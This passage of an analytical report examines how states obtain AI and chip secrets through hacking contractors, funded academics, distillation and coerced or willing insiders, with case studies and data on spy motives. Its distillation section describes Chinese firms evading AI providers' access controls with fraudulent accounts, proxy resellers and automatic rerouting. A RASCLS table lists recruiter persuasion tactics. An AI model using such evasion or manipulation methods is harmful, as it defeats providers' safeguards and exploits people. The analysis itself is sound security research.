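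A company that reports a software flaw under the Chinese rule could help someone else steal, even if it steals nothing itself and doesn't know what happens to its report. If an American AI company used the flawed software to run its servers, an intelligence service with early access to the report might exploit the flaw to reach model weights before the AI company could install a fix. No public case shows this happening.

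### Contractors who sell break-ins

In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, sales brochures and years of chat messages. They showed that i-Soon sold surveillance tools and stolen data to the police, the MSS and the military. Its staff complained about low pay, and its managers worried about winning the next contract. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which supports the view that the files were real.

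American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers in March 2025. They allege that the company worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They also allege that i-Soon sometimes hacked targets at a bureau's request and sometimes broke in on its own initiative, without a government order, and then looked for a buyer.

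Prosecutors allege closer supervision in the case against Xu Zewei. According to the Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau directed Xu while he worked for the company Shanghai Powerock Network. On 19 February 2020 he allegedly confirmed to an officer that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. Prosecutors say the officer told him three days later to target the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and that Xu later reported he had their contents. They also connect him to Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

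Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. He faces nine counts. He pleaded not guilty and insists that Italy detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large in October, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) calls Xu a Chinese official, but the Justice Department describes him as a contractor's employee. The difference matters because a government can instruct its own officials but has to hire, persuade or force a company to help.

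The Justice Department chose the first of those explanations. It alleges that the state uses many private companies to hide its part in hacking, and that these companies are "motivated by profit". If that is right, the state directed Xu's firm but did not compel it. The arrangement also has drawbacks for the state, because contractors working for profit break into far more computers than the state needs and sell what it does not want to others.

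### A funder whose purpose the researchers did not know

A state can also put an organisation between itself and foreign experts, so that the experts never learn whom they are helping. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that the China General Technology Research Institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS and existed mainly to fund research that improves the ministry's technical ability to spy. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). Their subjects included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside something that looks innocent).

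MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. Nobody needed to threaten or recruit them, because they would probably have been glad to do the same research for any respectable funder. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". The public alert gives MI5's conclusion without the intelligence behind it, so outsiders cannot judge how close the institute's ties to the ministry are or whether the institute had a choice about them.

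The warning changed the academics' legal position. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, a person can commit an offence by materially assisting a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that, after the public alert, anyone still working with the institute ought to know. ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told universities to "end all arrangements" with it.

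Universities may struggle to comply because the institute's money can reach a British researcher through a partner at a Chinese university. Wonkhe notes that Britain has no national database of international collaborations and that the ultimate source of overseas funding is very hard to trace. Checking a partner's name against every public list might not reveal which organisation is paying for the work.

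### Distillation

The state's role is harder to determine when Chinese AI companies train their models on the answers of American models, because this also improves the companies' own products.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China the same month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

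Then, in April, the White House accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract data from American AI systems, according to The Korea Daily. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had named. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), estimates that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. It also lists the American models that each company targeted (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

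According to the advisory, the companies hid by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out information about the user, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

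DeepSeek had already disputed part of this. The advisory claims that DeepSeek used distillation to train its R1 reasoning model. During peer review of a paper on R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that its training data from the web would have contained some AI-generated text. If OpenAI's models were among those DeepSeek distilled for R1, the two accounts cannot both be right, and the advisory's public summary does not include data that would settle the matter.

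There is also a dispute over whether to call the practice theft. Fortune (2026), covering Anthropic's accusation in February, raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic and the agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. They object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of terms of use. Breaking a contract is wrong, but it is a different wrong from bribing an engineer for the model weights.

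### Did the state direct it?

The only statement about government involvement in the advisory's summary is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction. In the Xu case, prosecutors allege that an officer chose which mailboxes to target and received reports on the results. The public accusations about distillation contain no comparable evidence, such as an official's list of capabilities to extract, money tied to the extraction, or delivery of the collected answers to a state agency.

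Commercial self-interest explains most of what the accusers describe. According to the agencies, distillation made it much faster and cheaper to develop a frontier model. The six companies compete with one another for customers, so each would have had reason to distill even if its rivals had not. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that wanted the best available model would do this, but so might a contractor working for a government agency.

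Some American officials believe the Chinese government coordinates these efforts. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee in June 2026 that China had "orchestrated" a campaign combining hacking, spies, academic collaboration and investment to take American technology (Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The Chinese government wants the country to catch up in AI and has enough leverage over these companies to stop them, so its inaction is a choice. But allowing companies to do something profitable is different from forcing them to do it, and the government can benefit without asking them to.

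American courts also treat theft and state involvement as separate questions. In August 2026, a federal judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of economic espionage, because the evidence did not prove he intended to work with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Similarly, proof that a company collected chatbot answers does not establish a link to the state.

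On the present evidence, the companies most likely distilled American models for their own benefit, while the government knew and did not object. Some of them may also have passed what they learned to the government, which could easily arrange this through the leverage described above, but establishing that would require separate evidence.

### How a compelled firm differs from a compelled person

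A company usually has more to lose in its home country than an emigrant does. An engineer in California may have little left in China except her parents, but a Chinese AI company has its licences, data centres, customers and most of its staff there. Its managers can bargain, ask for a written request or consult lawyers, none of which is easy for a frightened individual. But they cannot move the company abroad without permission, as the founders of Manus discovered.

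Complying also puts a company's foreign sales at risk, because foreign governments could exclude it from their markets if its spying for the state became known. An executive can give this to an official as a reason to leave the company alone, and an official who wants the company to succeed abroad may agree. A company that sells only at home cannot make this argument, which may be one reason why contractors such as i-Soon do this work.

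A company's help is harder to keep secret than an individual's. An engineer who copies files alone may tell nobody, whereas a company needs managers to approve the work, technicians to do it and accountants to record the payment. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 employees know about an operation and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. At i-Soon, a large group of poorly paid people shared such a secret, and whoever posted the company's files exposed years of work for dozens of state customers at once.

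The staff may not know they are part of anything secret. An employee whose manager asks for a summary of a competitor's methods will probably assume the request is ordinary business. If she suspects something, the pressure on her comes from her employer instead of an intelligence officer, and the immediate threat is to her job. A state can therefore compel one executive and get the help of a whole department that has had no contact with the state.

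The largest difference is that companies often want the same thing as the state. On 24 November 2026, an American jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud, crimes it committed while becoming one of the world's biggest suppliers of wireless network equipment (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). The jury found it guilty on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted it of racketeering and of conspiring to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence the company in September 2027 (Morales, 2026, *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*).

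Prosecutors had alleged that Huawei offered bonuses to employees who obtained confidential information from competitors. A company that pays its staff to do this has a commercial reason for it, and the trade-secrets conviction did not require proof that the Chinese government had ordered anything. The result may still have served the government's plans. The Megaspeed case is similar, because its Chinese customers already had reason to want American chips. When theft is profitable, a government that wants foreign technology needs to threaten only the companies that are unwilling to take part.

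### Treating ownership as a risk

Foreign governments and companies often cannot tell which Chinese firms are under pressure, so some restrict whole categories of firms. Anthropic barred the use of its services in China over "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), but Chinese groups could get around this by buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic does not serve.

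Anthropic's stated reason was that companies controlled by authoritarian states such as China face legal requirements to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which are hard to resist whatever the people inside the companies want. It also worried that such companies would use its models to help foreign militaries and would distil them to build competing products.

The argument about compulsion resembles the American regulators' case against Huawei's equipment and is a defensible basis for choosing customers. The test for access depends on a company's ownership, not its employees' nationality, so a Chinese engineer at a German firm keeps her access, while the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group loses it even if it employs no Chinese citizens.

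Majority ownership, though, is a crude measure of state influence. A 1% golden share with a board seat would not trigger the rule. Yet a family business with a Chinese parent company would fall under it even if it had no contact with any intelligence service. The rule also cannot stop anyone who lies about who they are. Anthropic disclosed the 24,000 fraudulent accounts five months after announcing the rule, so a company determined to distil Claude could evidently still get access. Firms that respected the ban lost a service they might have used honestly.

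At the June hearing in Washington, some witnesses and lawmakers warned that sweeping measures against private Chinese companies, and against students and researchers of Chinese descent, would undermine American security. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". For companies, that would mean finding out who appoints the directors, who pays for the work and where its results go, which takes longer than checking where the parent company is based.

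## What motivates insiders who steal secrets

An employee who steals her employer's files risks her career and perhaps prison, so her motives are often harder to see than those of a company, which usually steals technology for profit. Debt, anger, conviction or ambition may lead to a theft that ends up helping a government, even if no official threatened anyone.

### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

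Intelligence officers often sort motives with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Burkett (2013) explains the categories in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, and argues that recruiters should stop relying on them.

Money as a motive includes what it can buy, such as schooling for children or a way out of a country. Burkett's examples of ideology include Ana Montes, an American defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while living only on her government salary. Ego covers the wish for recognition or revenge, as when an officer whose superiors have passed him over wants to hurt the organisation.

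Coercion, the "C" in MICE, mostly means blackmail. The typical victim has done something wrong or embarrassing and cooperates to avoid punishment or exposure. But the term also covers an engineer who has done nothing wrong and is pressured through a father who cannot leave China. An employer can reduce the risk of blackmail by making it safe to admit mistakes, but that does not protect employees who are pressured through their families.

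### Burkett's alternative

Burkett thinks MICE is too shallow to explain why people spy, and gives Aldrich Ames as an example. Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell some information once, for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and did not threaten him. He told Ames that the KGB cared only about his safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might expose him to the CIA. Ames then wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's assets in the Soviet Union.

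Money explains why Ames went to the embassy, but not why he gave away so much more than he had planned to. Burkett also worries that MICE teaches officers to look for weaknesses and use them to control people. An officer who believes an asset only wants money may cut off payments to enforce discipline, and an asset who had been committed to helping may then start doing it only for the money.

Burkett's replacement, RASCLS, takes its six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's research on persuasion:

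| Principle | What people tend to do | How a recruiter can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Return favours | Help with a visa or a small problem, then ask for something back |
| Authority | Comply with people who seem powerful or expert | Hint at special influence or a strong organisation |
| Scarcity | Value what may soon be gone | Present the offer as a brief opportunity |
| Commitment and consistency | Act in line with what they have already done | Ask for an internal phone directory before asking for secrets |
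| Liking | Agree with people who resemble and appreciate them | Find shared interests and become a confidant |
| Social proof | Copy others when unsure | Mention people who made the same choice |

This better explains how a recruiter leads someone from a first meeting to a serious betrayal. It is less useful for counting cases, because it describes the recruiter's technique rather than what the recruit hoped to gain or avoid. Burkett gives no figures showing that officers trained in RASCLS recruit better agents.

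RASCLS does not include threats, and one of Burkett's own examples suggests that this is a gap. He writes that Chinese and North Korean interrogators got captured American airmen to confess falsely to germ warfare without threats or torture, by having them write down small criticisms of the United States and then defend and expand them. But Albert Biderman, whose research on these interrogations Burkett cites, listed isolation, exhaustion and threats among the methods used, so persuasion and coercion can evidently work together.

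### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, gives the most detailed public count of motives. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including a few who were never convicted because they died, defected or received immunity. Coders worked from court documents, press reports and books. When someone had several motives, the coders ranked them. Herbig acknowledges that the ranking was subjective and that they did not interview the spies.

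The table gives each person's only or main motive, grouped by when the person began spying.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

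"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so it includes communists and people attached to a second homeland. "Ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover, a relative or a handler.

Coercion was the main motive for about 2% of these people and played some part for 11 of them, or about 5%. Seven of the 11 began before 1980. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Berlin Wall, after which communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer threaten the relatives of people in the West, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail over it less effective. Both changes came too late to explain the figures, because coercion had already almost disappeared among people who began in the 1980s, and the Wall stood for nearly all of that decade.

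At least 31 of the 67 people who began spying after 1989 had foreign relatives, but coercion contributed to only two cases in that group. Even among spies, then, having family abroad was weak evidence that anyone had used the family as leverage.

The 2% figure is weak evidence about foreign engineers at AI companies, because Herbig counted only American citizens and most of the cases involved government secrets. Herbig left out Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese courier in one of the cases, because Kang was not an American citizen. The count therefore omits the people over whom a foreign state has the most legal power.

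About 60% of the insiders who began after 1989 volunteered, so a foreign service could have coerced only a minority from the start. Among the rest, friends or family recruited 40% and foreign intelligence services recruited 60%. The services therefore recruited roughly 16 people, which is too few to show how often they use threats.

### Informants of the Stasi

In the late 1960s Manfred Hempel, a senior officer in the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, wrote a dissertation on what made informants cooperate. He gave a written questionnaire to a representative selection of informants in the Potsdam district, all of them East German citizens. They chose motives from a list and also described them in their own words. Hempel sorted the answers into eight types of motive, and one person could have several.

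The survey asked why people had first agreed to cooperate and why they were still doing so:

| Motive | At recruitment | At the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that society needed it | 60.5% | 78.0% |
| Moral duty or conscience | 49.1% | 70.4% |
| Practical goals in life | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| Personal advantage | 27.4% | 21.6% |
| Pressure or compulsion | 23.4% | 12.6% |
| Doing it for its own sake | 11.9% | 25.4% |
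| Seeking success or avoiding failure | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Identifying with others | 11.2% | 7.9% |

Nearly a quarter of Hempel's informants reported pressure at recruitment, more than four times the share of Herbig's spies for whom coercion played any part. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the informants described their own experience while Herbig's coders judged other people's. But one would expect a large difference. Most of the American spies were helping a foreign state that could not arrest them at home, and they could have gone to the FBI. The informants lived under the state that was recruiting them and had no independent authority to turn to. In this respect they resemble people whose own government compels them.

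The archive that published the dissertation states that Stasi officers rarely chose blackmail deliberately, although they used coercive methods comparatively often in the 1950s and 1960s. This is compatible with the 23.4% figure, because an officer may believe he has only asked for help while the person he is asking worries about what happens to people who refuse.

Pressure had become a much less common motive by the time of the survey, and Hempel found the drop too large to be due to chance. He concluded that the work itself and the Stasi's deliberate influence had changed informants' attitudes. People may come to believe in work they began reluctantly, if only because believing in it is easier to live with. About half of the informants recalled having moral qualms when they began their secret work, and 29% still had them.

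However, the informers gave these answers to the Stasi, and it was safer to tell the secret police that they served out of duty than out of fear. The true share who informed under pressure was therefore probably higher. The main survey also covered only people who were still informing, so it left out anyone who gave in to pressure and later managed to stop.

Motive made some difference to the quality of informants' work. According to Hempel, 21.4% of informants who still felt pressure produced poor results, compared with 7.2% of all informants. But most of those under pressure did average or very good work by the Stasi's standards.

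#### How freedom to refuse affects motive

The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs concluded from the Stasi's files that the less freedom people had to refuse, the more often they cooperated because of pressure or an immediate advantage, and the less often out of conviction (in Litzcke and Schwan, *Nachrichtendienstpsychologie 3*, 2005). He expected pressure to matter most in prisons, less in the army, even less in ordinary East German life, and hardly at all among agents abroad, who could escape it at any time. He presented this ranking as an assumption that the evidence could not conclusively prove.

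Prisons also show how official records can hide coercion. In 1987, the Stasi recruited 166 informers among prisoners awaiting trial. By its own count, 55% wanted to make amends, 40% hoped for personal advantages such as early release, and 5% hoped to be allowed to move to West Germany. These figures add up to 100%, so the Stasi recorded nobody as acting under pressure, even though all of them were its prisoners. Müller-Enbergs suspects that many gave the answer their jailers wanted to hear. When prisoners withdrew applications to emigrate, the Stasi took this as a sign of remorse, but few could have resisted the pressure to withdraw.

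An engineer in California with parents in China is hard to place in this ranking. She can refuse because she is abroad, but her parents cannot leave the state's reach. Müller-Enbergs's view that agents abroad could always escape pressure does not account for pressure through relatives, which Herbig names as one of the two most common ways of coercing Americans during the Cold War.

The comparison with the Stasi is also limited because most of its informants reported on other East Germans rather than stealing technology from foreign companies. Copying source code is much riskier than passing on gossip about a colleague, so pressure that makes someone inform might not be enough to make them steal.

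### Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall

The two most important spies in the American atomic bomb project were volunteers who acted from conviction. Klaus Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist, had been a Communist activist and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. When he began working on nuclear weapons there, he told a German Communist that he had information the Soviet Union might want. He kept spying after Britain sent him to join the American project.

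In 1944 Ted Hall, at 19 the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, approached a Soviet representative in New York. According to notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took from the agency's archive, Hall explained that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with the atomic bomb. Since nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, he wanted the Soviet Union to keep up with the work so that no one could blackmail it at a peace conference. When the American government released decrypted Soviet cables in 1995, Hall defended himself on similar grounds, suggesting that a lasting American monopoly might have led to atomic war.

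Hall's reasons stayed consistent over fifty years, but his account of what he had meant to do changed. He later claimed that he had meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed. According to the notes from 1944, he said at the time that the Soviet Union should also follow the progress of the experiments.

#### Fuchs's doubts

Fuchs stopped meeting his courier early in 1949 and confessed to British investigators in 1950. He wrote that he had once believed he should put the Party before his conscience, and had divided his mind so that one part could be friends with his colleagues while the other spied on them. He claimed that by 1949 he no longer believed the Party should come first. He also wanted to keep suspicion off his friends at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory.

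His doubts may have been genuine, but other explanations fit too. He may have discovered that he was under investigation, and his interrogator had led him to think he could keep his job if he confessed. After his release from prison he moved to East Germany and told KGB officers in a Moscow restaurant that bourgeois ideas had influenced him for a time, and that he had since corrected himself. Even a man who spied from conviction gave very different accounts of his beliefs, each suited to its listeners, so a defendant's later statement is not enough on its own to establish why he acted.

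#### Relatives and payments

Several atomic spies had help from their families. Fuchs's sister, Kristel Heineman, helped him make contact with his courier. David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos laboratory, spied with the help of his sister's husband, Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass later testified against his sister and Rosenberg, and the American government executed them both. Family ties could make spying easier to start and harder to stop, because a spy who confessed would endanger the relatives who had helped him. In the coercion described earlier, by contrast, officials use relatives who have done nothing as hostages.

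The KGB also paid people who had not asked for money. Fuchs eventually accepted some, and told his courier he did so to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payments to "morally bind" its spies. A payment removes any doubt in the spy's mind about what he is doing. It also makes confession more dangerous, since a prosecutor can argue that an idealist who took cash was selling secrets. There is no sign, though, that the KGB ever threatened Fuchs or Hall with exposure.

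Soviet communism attracted educated people in many countries, and no government today has an ideology with that kind of international appeal. An AI researcher might still act from nationalism, or from a belief, similar to Hall's, that no single country or company should control the most powerful systems. Someone with that belief would not need to be threatened, and might have no family connection to the country she helped.

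### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, who committed the best-known theft of AI secrets to reach an American jury, wanted to run his own company. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

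The Justice Department put the total at more than 2,000 pages. The pages described the data centres where Google trains its AI models, including Google's own AI chips, systems built from graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

In June 2022, a few weeks after the first uploads, the head of a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By 2023 Ding was setting up his own AI company in China as its chief executive, while still working for Google. Prosecutors presented evidence that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

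Late that year he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. Such programmes offer money and other support to people who bring expertise to China. In his application he promised to help the country reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

Lawyers for Ding, the former Google engineer, argued that the files were not really secret, since thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge acquitted him of economic espionage in August, but the trade-secret convictions still stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison.

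In MICE terms, money and ego explain most of what Ding did. His talent application is the best evidence that patriotism motivated him, but people who apply for government support tend to write what the government wants to read. The application does show that he approached the state for help, which a coerced insider would not normally do. No court found that anyone had forced him, and a coercion defence would have contradicted his lawyers' claim that he took nothing secret.

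### Other AI and chip cases

Commercial motives were also prominent in a case involving TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process. They alleged that one of them, who had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment supplier Tokyo Electron, got the information from former colleagues to help his new employer win more business from TSMC. The prosecutors did not accuse any government of ordering the theft.

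In February 2026, American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing processor trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. The charges were for theft of trade secrets, not economic espionage, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the engineers intended to help the Iranian government. The engineers might have wanted to help a government, find work, impress someone or satisfy an official who was pressing them. Neither the public charges nor the destination of the files shows which.

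No court has found that a state coerced the defendants in any of these AI and chip cases. The reported sentencings of Lai, Chen and Tang, who claimed they had been pressured, also include no such finding.

### How motives mix and change

Most insiders have more than one motive, as did 45 of the 67 Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, had several. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born American businessman who was working for a Chinese handler, paid for Bergersen's gambling in Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. Kuo also let him believe that the information was going to Taiwan. Herbig concludes that money came first for Bergersen, followed by his wish to please a generous friend and his hopes for a better career.

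The FBI filmed the two men in a car as Kuo put a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen worried aloud that he would go to prison if anyone learned what he had shared. Nothing suggests that Kuo threatened him, but Bergersen no longer needed a threat to understand that a quarrel with Kuo might send him to prison.

Ames later said that the payments had mattered to him more as proof that he was not a failure than for what they could buy. Unexplained deposits can therefore show an investigator that an intelligence service paid someone, without necessarily showing why that person spied.

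An insider who starts out of greed may continue for fear of exposure. Hempel's figures suggest that some informants who started under pressure later came to believe in the work. A database that records one main motive for each person misses such changes. Investigators would learn more by asking separately why someone agreed to the first request, why she kept going, and what would have happened if she had tried to stop.

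### Why known cases may undercount coercion

Court cases leave out spies who were never caught, and they rely on defendants who, as Müller-Enbergs points out, are recalling what they thought years earlier. Memoirs are no better as evidence, because former agents who write them like to emphasise their ideals, and those who spied for money seldom write any.

Courts have little legal reason to look into whether an insider was coerced. An American defendant who pleads duress generally has to show a threat of imminent death or serious injury and no reasonable way to escape it. A threat to take away a father's pension or passport would not qualify, so a defence lawyer would raise it mainly to seek a lighter sentence. Many espionage cases also end in plea bargains, without a jury hearing evidence about motive. The lack of court findings of coercion is therefore weak evidence that insiders were not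 coerced.

Known cases could understate or overstate how common coercion is, because coerced and willing insiders may be caught at different rates. Suppose a state has coerced 10% of the insiders working for it, and investigators catch 20% of the willing ones. If coerced insiders do as little as possible and investigators catch only 10% of them, they will make up about 5% of known cases, or about half their real share. If fear makes them more likely to make mistakes or confess, and investigators catch 40% of them, they will make up about 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

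Coercion would have to be greatly undercounted to be the usual motive among people like those in Herbig's study. The Stasi survey is the better guide to people whose own government can reach them or their families, and even in that survey most informants named reasons other than pressure.

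## How reliable coerced insiders are

An intelligence service that has forced someone to help still has to decide how far to rely on her. She may do what an officer asks and still be a poor source, so it helps to split reliability into five questions:

1. Will she comply with a request?
2. Will she make an effort beyond the bare request?
3. Will she tell the truth about what she knows and what she can reach?
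4. Will she keep quiet?
5. Will she stay loyal if her employer or its government offers to protect her?

An engineer who copies only the file an officer named, and doesn't mention the better file next to it, has complied without making an effort. If she also tells the officer that she can't open the better file, she has lied. An officer who only counted the files she delivered would not notice the lack of effort or the lie.

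The table sets out what one would expect from each motive before looking at any cases.

| Question | Coerced insider | Ideological volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Comply? | Probably, while she believes the threat, though she may stall | Yes, if she agrees with the request |
| Make an effort? | Enough to avoid punishment | Often more than the handler asks for |
| Tell the truth? | She has reason to understate her access | Usually, unless she is a plant or wants to steer the handler |
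| Keep quiet? | Fear keeps her silent, but she also wants a way out | Usually, though she may confide in people who share her beliefs |
| Stay loyal if offered protection? | Doubtful, if the offer also covers whoever the state is threatening | More likely, unless she has lost faith |

### Why threats might produce worse sources

An insider who spies only to avoid a threatened loss gains nothing by doing more than the threat requires. Her handler can rarely see what she could have taken, so she can do very little and blame her employer's security. A volunteer wants the operation to succeed and will look for things the handler did not know to request. This initiative matters in technology espionage because an intelligence officer often cannot tell which of a laboratory's files are valuable.

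People who have run agents tend to agree that willing ones are better. During the Second World War, MI5 turned captured German spies into double agents, and the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman chaired the committee that decided what they could tell the Germans. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he first wrote as an official report in 1945, Masterman (1972) judged that an agent who took an interest in the messages was "worth far more than one working under compulsion and against the grain". Almost all unwilling or doubtful agents held back part of their story, which might include a signal that would warn the Germans of their capture. He also thought that a man who had changed sides to save his life might despise himself some months later and prefer death to carrying on.

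*Observations on the Double Agent*, an article Begoum wrote for the CIA's journal about twenty years after the United States entered that war, supports a similar view. Begoum thought it unlikely that someone who agreed under duress would really change loyalties. Many such agents became "piston agents", whose attitudes changed with their visas as they travelled between the two sides. Begoum also warned that an officer who applied pressure bluntly might drive an agent to tell the other side everything to escape.

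Begoum made one notable exception, for the agent who had served the first side unwillingly and is relieved when the second side finds him. This is a problem for a state that coerces people, because the people it forces to help are the easiest for its opponents to win over.

German intelligence recruited Charlie, MI5's name for a British subject of German origin, in Cologne in 1938. He worked for it very reluctantly because it threatened reprisals against his brother in Germany. In Britain he came under MI5's control, and Masterman calls him "entirely loyal", so the threat had made him work for Germany without keeping him on its side. Of all the wartime agents in Masterman's account, he most resembles an engineer in California with parents in China, because he lived abroad, had another citizenship, and had a relative the state could hurt.

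Charlie's position also shows how an insider can switch sides without causing the threat to be carried out. As a double agent he could keep appearing to obey, so the Germans had no reason to punish his brother. An engineer who reported an approach could do the same if her government wanted to run her as a double agent, but her parents would be in danger if the officer found out.

Hempel's survey of Stasi informants comes closest to measuring effort. Informants who still felt under pressure were about four times as likely as the rest to do poor work, though most of the pressured informants did adequate work. Poor work may also have led to pressure, because an officer is more likely to put pressure on an informant who delivers little. The Stasi's reluctance to recruit by blackmail is consistent with Masterman's judgement, although the Stasi had plenty of willing informants and therefore little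 need for blackmail.

Coercion may also damage the relationship between handler and agent, though this is harder to measure. Braat and de Jong (2022), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, suggest that Cold War agents and double agents wanted trust and gratitude from their handlers, not just money. That kind of relationship is difficult to build after threatening someone's father, though the KGB managed it with at least one coerced agent, John Vassall.

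### Why a threat can still work

A threat to an insider's relatives can last as long as the relatives live. Political news from home can weaken an insider's conviction, but a daughter's concern for her parents does not depend on politics. She may hate her handler and still deliver on time. As Charlie's case shows, however, she will look for another way to keep her parents safe, and the handler may lose her if someone offers one.

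Officers can also mix pressure with reward. MI5 let agents who worked voluntarily keep a percentage of the money the Germans sent them. The Germans paid about £85,000 in all. Masterman advised settling generous terms early, because an agent who handled large sums but received little would become resentful. Someone a service first threatens and then pays has two reasons to continue, and she may find it easier to think of herself as well paid than as a victim.

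Volunteers have faults too, and the worst is that they may be plants. Juan Pujol García, the Catalan whom MI5 codenamed Garbo, offered his services to German intelligence in order to deceive it, and according to MI5, he did so before he joined the British system. Masterman considered him the greatest of the double agents. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB used the same trick on the CIA in the 1980s, sending an officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, as a "dangle", or false volunteer, as part of a campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, its source inside the CIA. Begoum calls volunteers "tricky customers" for this reason, but adds that some of the best American operations began with them.

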